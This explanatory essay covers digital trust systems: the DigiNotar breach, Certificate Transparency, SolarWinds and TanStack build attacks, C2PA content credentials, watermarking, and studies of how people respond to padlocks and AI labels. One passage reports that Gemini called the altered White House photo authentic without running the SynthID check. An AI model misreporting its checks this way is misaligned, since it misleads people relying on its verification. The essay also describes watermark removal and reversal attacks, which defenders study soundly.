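Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, reports in *Black Tulip* (2012) that an intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June. The machines that issued certificates had no direct internet connection, but the intruder reached them on 1 July through other compromised computers on the network and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The secret keys were in a separate hardware device, which staff activated with smartcards. While a key was active, the intruder could use it to sign false certificates without stealing it.

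DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the problem. It had missed one that covered every address ending in google.com. In August someone used that certificate against people in Iran. The attacker probably planted false entries in the servers that translate web addresses into numerical ones, so a person who typed Gmail's address reached the attacker's machine. Browsers normally show a warning when an impostor has no certificate for the address, but this attacker had one for google.com and could read the traffic or show a fake login page.

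Many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server received such requests about the Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The checks protected nobody because DigiNotar had not revoked the certificate. The usual figure of 300,000 victims comes from this count of addresses, but it is a very rough estimate because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

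The attack came to light because Chrome had a short built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. A Chrome user in Iran got a warning and asked about it on a Google help forum on 28 August.

Revocation works only if the authority knows what to revoke. Fox-IT found 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had controlled all eight issuing servers and tampered with the logs, most of which were on those servers. The software may also have been able to give a false certificate the same serial number as a genuine one. The only safe course was to distrust everything DigiNotar had issued. Browser makers removed the company from their trust lists within two weeks, and it was bankrupt before the end of September.

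Removing DigiNotar ended the danger, but honest websites lost their certificates too. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, reports in *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) that the government advised citizens not to log in to sites with DigiNotar certificates until the sites had replaced them.

### A public log of every certificate

Seven weeks passed between the first false certificate and the forum post. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to shorten that gap. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. Since 2018 Chrome has refused new certificates without receipts. A false certificate for google.com must therefore appear in a log, where Google can see it, or Chrome will reject it.

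The log's operator can't quietly delete an entry. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one number represents the whole log. Anyone who saved last week's number can check that the current log still contains everything last week's did.

The logs have exposed failures. In September 2015 Google found in them a certificate for google.com that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without permission. Symantec called it a test, but its audits eventually found more than 2,600 improper test certificates. Google later decided to remove Symantec's old certificates from Chrome's trust list. This took over a year, until October 2018, because so many honest websites depended on them.

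But public logs only help if someone checks them. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare disclosed that a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, had issued twelve unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service since February 2024. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's own monitoring had missed them. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused them.

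### Credentials without vetting

Fraudsters can get valid certificates without breaking into a certificate authority. For an ordinary certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the web address, for example by asking the applicant to put a random code on the site. The process is automatic and often free. A fraudster who registers an address that looks like a bank's controls that address, so the certificate is accurate. The certificate protects the victim's password from eavesdroppers, but the fraudster still receives the password. By early 2021, more than four-fifths of the phishing sites that the security firm PhishLabs examined had certificates.

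Twitter's blue tick failed differently, because the company changed what the tick meant. Until November 2022, Twitter gave it free to prominent accounts after checking who ran them. On 9 November, two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the same tick for about $8 a month without checking identity. The next day a fake account with a tick, @EliLillyandCo, posted "We are excited to announce insulin is free now." The real account of the drug company Eli Lilly had the less official-looking name @LillyPad.

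The post stayed up for hours, and the real Eli Lilly apologised for the confusion. Its share price fell by more than 4% the following day, though other drug makers' shares fell too, so the post may have had little to do with it. Twitter suspended sales of the tick within days. When sales resumed in December, Twitter required buyers to confirm a phone number and introduced gold ticks for companies and grey ones for governments. This made it harder to impersonate a company, but anyone could still buy the blue tick.

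Three years later, on 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined the platform, by then called X, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) reports that the Commission found the paid tick deceived users and exposed them to scams. The fine also covered X's failure to open up its advertising records and its data to researchers. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), from the Polish telecoms regulator UKE, notes that the law doesn't require platforms to verify anyone. X broke the law by suggesting that it had verified users. The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the tick, and in February 2026 X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

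Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar's certificates because they were independent of the company. X both issues the verified tick and runs the site that displays it, so no outside company could remove the tick from the page.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's network in September 2019. The hackers first inserted harmless test code into Orion, and in February 2020 they began inserting a backdoor, which lets an outsider control the computer.

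The attackers tampered with SolarWinds' software during the build, the step that turns the source code programmers write into the program customers install. Malware on the build machine swapped one source file for an altered copy while the build ran, then put the original back. Programmers who looked at the source code found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual and posted it on its website.

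Nearly 18,000 customers received the backdoored update to SolarWinds' Orion software, and its digital signature was valid. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, the original analysis by the security firm FireEye, describes how the backdoor avoided notice by staying inactive for up to two weeks, checking for security software, and disguising its messages as Orion's normal traffic. The hackers then spied on a much smaller group of customers, including US government agencies. FireEye discovered the operation in late 2020, after the hackers had broken into its own systems. The earliest backdoored file it described dates from 24 March, so the update had been in circulation for about eight months.

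The main technical remedy is a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into an identical file. Ordinary builds often don't, because the file may contain the time of the build or the name of a folder. Once developers remove such differences, an independent party can build the program from the public source and compare hashes. A clean rebuild of the compromised SolarWinds software would have given a different hash from the released version. In the Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds*, David Wheeler says he knows of "only one strong countermeasure", verified reproducible builds. Customers can't check a program this way if its source code is secret, but the company can. SolarWinds announced a new system that runs builds in parallel and compares the results.

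Free software has gone further. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that the Linux distribution would block new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Gevers (2026), a member of that team, said in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions.

### The TanStack packages

Programmers who write in JavaScript download much of their code from npm, a public registry. Some npm packages carry a signed provenance record that names the code repository and the automated process that built them. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a popular set of web-development tools, and the packages carried valid provenance records.

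According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the attacker proposed a change to the project's code. An automatic job ran the proposed code before anyone had reviewed it, to measure how much it would add to the program's size. The code put altered files in a cache of components that the project's jobs share to save time. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer approved an unrelated fix, which started the release process. The process loaded the altered files from the cache. They searched the build machine's memory for a temporary token, which npm accepts as proof that a request comes from TanStack's release process. They used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. The malware stole passwords and keys from anyone who installed it, then infected other packages the victim maintained. It spread to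 more than 170 packages.

SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard for these records, explains that the records named the correct repository and process, so a customer who checked for both would have accepted the packages. A stricter level of the standard requires the build service to keep one job from altering another's cache or reaching the signing credentials. A build service that met that level would have prevented this attack, but npm's built-in records guarantee only the level below.

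Outside researchers caught the attack by examining the packages. They reported it about 20 minutes after publication and listed telltale signs, including a large file of scrambled code. TanStack's own systems had raised no alarm. TanStack admits it was partly lucky, because the malware broke the project's tests, which made it easier to notice.

The malware also reached the computers of two OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the code it could read there included the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. The company announced this on 13 May but put off revoking the certificate for its Mac apps until 12 June, because macOS might otherwise have blocked genuine copies before users could update. Until then it relied on a second check by Apple, which had stopped approving new apps signed with the old certificate, so macOS would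 block a fake one by default. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that in a second attack, on 1 June, someone used a Red Hat employee's account to bypass code review and published at least 32 infected packages, again with valid provenance. A rebuild on a clean machine would have exposed TanStack's packages, since it wouldn't have used the poisoned cache. But the Red Hat attacker put the malicious changes into the code repositories, so a rebuild from the same code would probably have reproduced them.

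GitHub (2026), which owns npm and runs the service that built TanStack's packages, has since stopped untrusted jobs from changing the shared cache. Its update tool now waits three days before suggesting a new version, except for security fixes. That gives researchers ample time to examine a release if they need 20 minutes, but it would not have helped against the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for months. Maintainers can also require a person to approve each release, which would probably have stopped the TanStack attack. InfoQ (2026) points out, however, that the strongest protections are optional and that projects have adopted them unevenly.

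### The altered White House photograph

On 22 January 2026, the official White House account on X posted an altered photograph of the Minnesota protester Nekima Levy Armstrong that showed her in tears. No break-in was needed to publish it. Checking the channel would have confirmed the source, and a digital signature would have made the attribution firmer.

Comparing images exposed the alteration. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* set the picture beside one that Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had posted about half an hour earlier. The two looked the same except for the face, which was calm in Noem's version. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was present, also said that the protester had not cried, and Fortune (2026) reports that she released her own video of the arrest the next day.

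The watermark was less help. SynthID reads the hidden watermark that Google's AI tools add to images. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that a first SynthID check indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture. Google asked for more tests, which gave inconsistent results, including one that the picture was authentic, and it didn't explain the discrepancy. Farid told CBS that the edit was probably made with AI, though he couldn't tell how. These uncertainties didn't matter much once people could see the original photo.

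If Noem hadn't posted her photograph first, the public would have had to weigh the government's other photograph against the arrested woman's word until her video came out. Both photographs came from officials of the same government, so people could compare them only because those officials had failed to coordinate.

The correction was accurate but had little effect on the source. A White House spokesman responded that "the memes will continue." The Intercept asked two defence lawyers about the consequences. One thought the picture might prejudice the case against the protester and would use it as evidence of a political prosecution, while the other expected no meaningful sanction from a judge. The account was unlikely to lose many followers, since most of them presumably share its view of her.

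AI-altered posts can also make a channel's other posts harder to trust. Earlier in January, Trump had posted a photograph of the captured Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in handcuffs. Poynter describes how journalists hesitated over it because of his earlier AI-altered posts, and how *The New York Times* got little help from AI detectors.

### What the same systems stop

Certificate failures make the news, but nobody counts the interceptions they prevent. An attack from before encryption became common on the web gives some idea of what certificates protect against. In early 2011, months before the DigiNotar attack, Tunisian internet providers inserted code into Facebook's login page to steal users' passwords. The page was unencrypted, so whoever controlled the network could change it without a false certificate. Facebook responded by sending Tunisian users to an encrypted version of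 the site.

To read the email of Gmail users in Iran, an attacker had to break into a Dutch company, and lost that access within weeks, after someone noticed. In 2019 Kazakhstan's government told citizens to install a government certificate that would let it read their encrypted traffic, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari blocked it. Chrome now loads well over 90% of pages over encrypted connections, so any café owner or phone company that wants to read its customers' email also needs a certificate that browsers accept.

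Software signatures likewise stop anyone between the publisher and the customer from altering an update. Even npm's weaker provenance records help against an impostor who uploads a package with a familiar name, since the impostor can't produce a record from the real project's repository. The SolarWinds and TanStack attackers had to get inside the publisher's own build process because tampering after the build would have been easy to detect. But a successful attack on the build process reaches every customer at once.

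### Repairs that media could borrow

Public logs would also work well for the certificates that identify who signed a picture. A newspaper could watch for certificates issued in its own name, as Google does. Logging the pictures themselves would achieve less. Poynter describes registering a photograph's hash, which reveals nothing about the image but establishes that the file existed by a certain date. Google can spot a false certificate because it knows which ones it asked for, but nobody checking a log of photographs would know that a picture of a street was staged.

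Revocation is harder for photographs than for websites. A website's operator can replace a revoked certificate the same day, but a photographer can't easily re-sign pictures that have already spread. If a camera maker's key leaks, revoking it casts doubt on every genuine picture signed with it. Independent timestamps would limit the damage. If a thief stole the key on 1 June, a picture timestamped in May could still be trusted, but a later one could not.

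Removing an authenticator from a trust list is also possible for media, with the same difficulty that browser makers had with Symantec.

The idea behind reproducible builds can be applied to photo editing, though not to the event photographed, which nobody can run again. If a news agency publishes the original photograph and a list of its edits, such as a crop and a 10% increase in brightness, anyone can repeat those steps and compare the result with the published picture. Cropping and brightening could not have produced the tears on Levy Armstrong's face. This check only works if the publisher is willing to release the original and the list, and viewers can get them.

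## Can a record of origin survive the open internet?

Viewers can compare a published photograph with its original only if some record of the original reaches them. Most pictures now reach people through social networks, messaging apps and screenshots, any of which can lose anything attached to the file.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the Content Credentials standard. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the coalition grew out of a 2021 partnership of six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, and now lists hundreds of members, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. Twitter was a member until Elon Musk bought it.

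### What the record contains

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a hash of the picture, leaving out the space reserved for the record, since writing the record there would change the hash. It lists this hash alongside statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the time, and the fact that a camera captured it. The camera then hashes each item on the list, puts those hashes into a short summary, signs the summary with its secret key, and attaches its certificate. If anyone later changes a pixel, the time or the model name, one of the hashes will no longer match.

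A checking tool works through this in reverse and looks for the signer's certificate on a trust list. According to Young and colleagues, since 2025 the coalition has run a programme that tests products and certificate authorities against the standard and maintains the official list.

### From the camera to the feed

If the photographer sends the file straight to a newspaper, the picture desk can verify that it is exactly what the camera signed, but not that the street was flooded, because the camera may have been pointing at a screen. Unless an independent timestamping service has also signed the record, the time comes only from the camera's clock, which the photographer can set.

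The picture desk then crops out a parked car, using an editing program that supports the standard. The cropped file has a new hash, so the program writes a second record that lists the crop, places the camera's record inside it and signs the result with its own certificate. A checker can verify both signatures, but it can match only the second hash to the file, because the camera's hash covers pixels that are no longer there. Without the original file to compare, the checker has to rely on the program's record that cropping was the only change.

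An editing program that ignores the standard will either discard the record or leave one that no longer matches the file. In the second case, the checking tool reports a mismatch, just as it would if a forger had added a body floating in the water.

When the newspaper posts the picture, the social network shrinks it, compresses it and usually deletes the attached data. The network could read the record first and show a label, but users would then have to trust that label. It could also sign a third record of its own changes, an option Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore. If the network does neither, a checker finds nothing, just as with a picture from an old camera or a fake whose maker never signed it. A screenshot never carries the record because it is a new file.

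### Getting a lost record back

A watermark can carry a reference number that a tool uses to find a stored copy of the record. An old, simple method shows why a signal in the pixels can outlast attached data. The marking program uses a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel, and makes the pixel one brightness level lighter or darker to match. With 256 levels, the change is too small to see. To find the mark, the decoder multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by the pattern's value for that pixel, then adds up the results.

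In an unmarked picture the positive and negative products mostly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, the total for a million pixels will usually be within about 50,000 of zero. In a marked picture every pixel contributes an extra 1, which adds 1,000,000, twenty times that amount. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its size, the mark adds 250,000 against noise of about 25,000, so it still stands out, provided the decoder can work out which part of the pattern remains. In a scrap of 10,000 pixels the mark adds 10,000 against noise of about 5,000, which is too little for reliable detection.

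Google's SynthID replaces the fixed pattern with two neural networks, one that marks a finished picture and one that detects the mark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers have to trade picture quality against how much damage the mark survives and how much information it carries. A stronger mark survives more damage but is easier to see, and a longer message leaves fewer pixels for each digit.

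Gowal and colleagues compare watermarking systems that are each set to wrongly find a mark in one of every 1,000 unmarked pictures. Suppose 10,000 of a million uploads carry a mark, and a decoder at that setting finds 9,000 of them. It would also report marks on 990 unmarked uploads, so about 90% of its positive readings would be right. On the same mix of uploads, only 16% of flags from a content detector with 95% accuracy would be right.

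Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand than cropping. Gowal and colleagues accepted that perfect security is impossible and tried to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed invisible watermarks almost completely with little loss of quality. They also cite evidence that editing a picture with an AI image model can destroy marks built to withstand compression and resizing. Someone who runs a marked image through a second AI tool may therefore accidentally erase the first company's mark.

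A fingerprint needs no mark in the picture, but it gives weaker assurance because different pictures can share a code, and a forger can adjust a picture until it produces a chosen code. A code that is unaffected by small changes may also stay the same after an important one, such as altering the number on a street sign in the flood picture.

### Twenty results out of sixty

Young and colleagues found 20 high-confidence results among 60 combinations. In 16 of them, a valid record is still attached to the file. In the other four, the attached record is missing or doesn't match, and the watermark leads to a stored record that does.

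The list excludes every result that depends on a fingerprint, even if the hash in the stored record exactly matches the file's. That seems too cautious, since an exact match is equally strong however the tool found the record. The exclusion rarely matters, though, because few files lose both their record and their watermark while staying otherwise identical.

The figure of 20 in 60 counts kinds of result, some far more common than others, so it is not a success rate. The four that rely on a watermark also need a file that nobody has recompressed, and social networks recompress nearly everything. So on an ordinary feed a watermark can provide a good lead, but only a network that preserves or renews the signed record can offer certainty about the file.

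All 60 combinations also assume that a company made and signed the file in its own data centre. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras and recorders can't give high-confidence results, because the owner controls the device and may be able to change what it signs. Makers would need to add a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the hardware where the signing code can run without the owner altering it.

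Phones are the easiest devices to secure, and personal computers are the hardest. Android and iOS can tell whether someone has removed the phone's built-in protections, and can confirm cryptographically that the expected signing program is running unmodified. Expensive cameras like those news photographers use may include secure chips.

Requiring photographers to go online to sign would exclude many who most need to prove what they saw, because they often work without an internet connection. Version 2.3 of the standard lets a certificate reflect how secure the signing device is. When Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, the coalition had not yet decided how apps should show this to viewers.

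### Nikon's signing camera

In August 2025 Nikon released an update that made the Z6III its first camera with an authenticity service, mainly for media organisations and for creators who need a high level of trust. Within weeks Adam Horshack found a way to use one of the camera's shooting modes to make it sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he obtained a valid signature on an entirely AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen.

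Nikon paused the service. It also confirmed that it would revoke every certificate issued so far, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Any genuine photographs that customers had signed with those certificates would lose their certification, as would the falsified pug image. PetaPixel notes that pausing the service only prevented new users from installing certificates. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other verification sites continued to accept the falsified images.

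After the DigiNotar break-in, a few browser makers could protect most web users by changing their trust lists. People viewing photographs are harder to protect this way, because many companies make the tools for checking them and a revocation protects only people whose tool looks it up. Horshack got a valid signature on a Nikon camera's false record of having captured a scene, without having to break Nikon's cryptography.

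### What the social networks keep

In October 2025 Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials, a signed record that named OpenAI as the issuer. They posted it to eight social networks with the default settings, and all eight deleted the record. Only YouTube gave any warning, by putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, which viewers see only if they click through to it.

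That test used a single video. In a larger audit the same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five networks. The networks labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own AI tools.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% each. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every network except Instagram had improved since October.

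IPTC (2026) traced many of the failures to mismatched formats. OpenAI and Google use a signed record to state that AI made an image, but they follow different versions of the standard. Meta puts the same statement in an unsigned data field.

| | OpenAI's images | Google's images | Meta AI's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Labelled | Labelled | Missed |
| Pinterest | Labelled | Missed | Labelled |
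| Instagram | Missed | Missed | Some labelled |

LinkedIn and Pinterest seem to have scored 67% because they recognised two of the three companies' output but missed the third's. A network that read all the formats could have labelled most of the test material. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the statement in both places.

However, anyone can edit unsigned data, so a network that relies on it will label a real photograph as AI-made if somebody has typed that into the field. Young and colleagues warn against showing viewers signed and unsigned information as if they were equally reliable.

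Some labels appear only if the uploader chooses to add them, which a forger would not do. When Young and colleagues posted an image with Content Credentials to several networks in February 2026, LinkedIn showed the credentials automatically, but the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube show a label that the uploader had chosen to add. The audits also used new files from companies that had promised to mark them, and nobody had tried to disguise the files, so the results are a best case for the system as it stood. California will require large platforms to keep and show records of origin from January 2027.

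### Looking for the watermark

The loss of attached records helped persuade OpenAI to add a second signal. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 19 May that its images would carry SynthID watermarks as well as Content Credentials. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio in July and its provenance work to text in the EU in October. By the May announcement, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID, according to PPC Land, up from about 10 billion a year earlier.

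OpenAI also opened a public checker that looks for both signals. If it finds neither, it gives no verdict on whether OpenAI's tools made the picture. That is right, because the picture may have lost both signals or come from another company's model.

Google and OpenAI use the same watermark but do not share a checker. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found in July that Google's Gemini could recognise only content from Google's own tools, so anyone checking a ChatGPT image had to use OpenAI's site. EBU Spotlight (2026), published by the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Meta has its own watermark and checker, that TikTok's checker covers only tools from its parent company ByteDance, and that OpenAI's checker doesn't accept video.

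In August 2026, when new rules in California and the EU took effect, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large AI providers. Seven seemed to have no public tool of their own for checking content. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

EBU Spotlight also found that SynthID failed to detect the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image. Reuters reported in July that Meta's checker failed on some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can remove the signal. That effect of cropping fits the arithmetic of the simple watermark.

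Part of the unreliability comes from the software used to check for the watermark. Gemini gave The Intercept contradictory answers about the White House photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong. It called the picture authentic without running the SynthID check, then ran the check on the next attempt and reported no Google mark. A chatbot that answers without running the check is worse than a tool that only returns "mark found" or "no mark found".

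### Making a real picture read as fake

A reversal attack uses the marking system itself to mislead people about where content came from. The rival fan needs no technical skill to give a real stadium photograph a tiny AI edit so that checkers label it AI-generated. A more skilled attacker could try to copy a watermark from an AI image onto a real one, which Young and colleagues consider difficult but possible, especially with machine learning.

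Attackers can also remove the marks from an AI image and sign it with a stolen certificate, adding a statement that a camera took it. A checker will accept the image until someone reports the theft and the trust list's maintainers respond. More crudely, attackers can change the date in a photograph's unsigned data, so that a flood from years ago seems to be happening now. A tool that displays only signed information would ignore the false date.

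The best defence against the rival fan is an earlier record of the real photograph. If photographers signed their originals and stored the records where any checker could search them, checkers could see that the camera's version came before the AI-marked one. Young and colleagues raise this possibility, but it depends on a shared store that does not yet exist.

Apple (2026) announced a different approach in September, called Apple Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro models. When the owner turns on a special mode, the camera's sensor signs the data it records, and Apple's cloud servers develop that data into a reference picture that nobody can alter. The Photos app shows it next to the main picture, so viewers can see for themselves whether an edit removed a blemish or a person. Software doesn't have to decide which edits matter. A stadium photograph with a reference picture would be hard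 to pass off as fake.

The sensor's signature and the cloud processing also give the phone's owner fewer chances to interfere. The owner could still photograph a screen, and the reference picture would show what was on it.

Apple's scheme will cover few pictures at first. Owners have to opt in, and at launch they can't take reference pictures in China or with an iPhone 18 Pro in the EU. Only the new Pro models can take the pictures, although PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*, written from a test version before the announcement, predicted that about 1.5 billion iPhones would gain the feature. It also concluded that Apple does not use Content Credentials, the standard adopted by Google's Pixel 10 and cameras from Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon. Apple's announcement doesn't mention the standard either. If Apple doesn't adopt it, a newspaper whose photographers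 use both iPhones and Leicas will need two ways of checking their work.

### What a valid record leaves open

Even a record that arrives intact does not prove that a picture is truthful. Someone can add Content Credentials to an old file with false statements about where it came from, or paste part of an AI-generated image into a picture without the editing history necessarily showing that AI made it. Anyone can also copy the Content Credentials icon onto a picture that has no record, as criminals copy pharmacy logos. Poynter compares the credentials to a nutrition label, which is apt partly because the producer writes both.

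The camera's signature also doesn't cover the caption, which somebody else writes. Publishers can put the caption inside the record using an additional specification described by IPTC. The signature would then identify who was responsible for the caption, but the reader would still have to decide whether to believe them.

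## Do people act on signals of authenticity?

A signed record helps readers only if they notice it, understand what it covers and act on it. Alternatively, a machine can check the record and refuse to continue if the check fails. Browser makers have tried both approaches and measured some of the results on millions of people.

### Company names and padlocks

A fraudster can get an ordinary web certificate for any address he controls. In 2007 certificate authorities began selling a more expensive kind, the Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which required a site's owner to prove that it was a registered company. Browsers displayed the company's name beside the web address so that customers might notice when a fake PayPal page lacked it.

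*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a Google experiment on whether people act on the company name that Chrome showed for sites with EV certificates. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from 1% of its users and kept showing it to another 1%, with millions of people in each group. On these sites, users submitted a form on 43.49% of page visits without the name and 43.45% with it. They let the browser fill in their credit card number at similar rates (55.9% without the name and 55.5% with it). People who saw the name opened the browser's panel of site information about 12 times as often, but they rarely did anything there, so many may have clicked by accident.

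The users in this test were on genuine sites, where overlooking a missing name did no harm. Thompson and colleagues therefore also showed 1,242 Americans and Britons a PayPal or HSBC login page, in some cases with the wrong country next to the company's name. No more than 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group remarked on it. One person who noticed that PayPal appeared to be Mexican added, "but it seems legit". The name could also mislead people who read it, because companies in different places can have the same name. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll legally registered a second Stripe, Inc., in Kentucky, and got an EV certificate for it.

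Apple had already removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome and Firefox followed in autumn 2019.

The browser padlock means only that the connection is encrypted, and most phishing sites have one too. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users for *It builds trust with the customers*, and 70% picked the correct meaning from a list. But most of them also picked wrong meanings, such as "it is safe to enter data", and only 11% chose the correct meaning alone. Google later said that only 11% could identify the icon's meaning, which is a harsh summary. Still, the extra beliefs are dangerous. Among people who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found an unfamiliar shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

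When Von Zezschwitz and colleagues randomly varied the icon on a mock-up of the shop, 74% of respondents who saw a padlock said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% who saw a neutral settings icon and 50% who saw no icon. This seems to contradict the Chrome experiment, in which hiding the company name changed almost nothing. One explanation is that people know the padlock much better than the company name. Another is that the survey asked them to judge whether the shop was trustworthy, which shoppers seldom stop to do. Chrome switched to the neutral icon in September 2023. Thurrott quotes Google's explanation that people misunderstood the padlock so often that the FBI had published guidance against relying on it.

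### Publishers and source ratings

Displaying a headline's publisher more prominently did not measurably help people judge whether the headline was true in two experiments. Many people would expect a publisher's name to be easier to use than a certificate, because readers already have opinions about newspapers. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, showed 562 Americans 24 headlines that had actually been published, half of them false, formatted as Facebook posts. Some participants saw no publisher, some saw its web address in small grey text, and some saw a large banner with its logo. The three groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. A second experiment with 1,845 people also found no effect from the banner.

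This is probably because the headlines had already given readers the same information. Headlines from distrusted publishers mostly looked implausible even without the name, and the correlation between trust in a publisher and belief in its headlines was 0.73, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In a later experiment with 2,007 people, the name did affect belief when it conflicted with the headline's plausibility. It lowered belief in plausible headlines from distrusted sites and raised belief in implausible ones from trusted sites.

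Lowering belief was not always an improvement. The researchers checked 120 plausible headlines from distrusted sites and found 65 entirely true and 34 at least partly false, with no evidence either way on the other 21. A good deepfake is also a plausible item from a poor source, but it is almost never true. The publisher's name may therefore be more useful against deepfakes than it was against the 2017 headlines.

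Expert ratings give readers more information than a logo. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) randomly offered people an incentive to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that puts a green shield beside news sites it rates as reliable and a red one beside those it doesn't. They surveyed 3,337 Americans in May and June 2020 and tracked the browsing of 968 of them. The shields changed the quality of the news people read by less than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ), and did not reduce belief in false stories about Covid-19 or Black Lives Matter.

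More than 65% of the people tracked had visited no unreliable site in the weeks before, so they had little to be warned about. Among the tenth with the worst news diets, the average reliability score rose by 5.4%, and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version ended. NewsGuard emphasises this result, but that group had fewer than 100 people, and Aslett and colleagues analysed it separately only after finding no average effect.

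### Provenance records and AI labels

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested signed records like those Content Credentials provide. They asked 595 people in the US and UK to rate each picture or video in a mock Twitter feed from 1 to 5, before and after provenance records were added. When a record revealed that an image combined several others, trust fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points, and people's beliefs moved closer to the truth. This is the best case for provenance records, because a forger would leave the combination out of the record.

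About half the participants saw a feed in which some records were incomplete or invalid. The table gives the change in trust.

| Record | Honest posts | Misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

An invalid record reduced trust in honest posts more than in misleading ones. Participants seem to have taken a problem with the record to mean that the picture was unreliable. Only a few posts carried each kind of record, so the particular pictures may explain part of the difference. The result is still worrying, because an ordinary edit can invalidate an honest photograph's record.

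AI labels are simpler, since they indicate only that AI made the item. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge 24 social media posts as true or false. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made images, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI image, and a third group saw labels with some mistakes.

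Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images were labelled, and 82.1% when they were not. The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Across all the posts, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. A statistic that compares how often people accept true claims with how often they accept false ones fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. Based on the study's averages, that is roughly equivalent to accepting 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them.

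### What a missing label suggests

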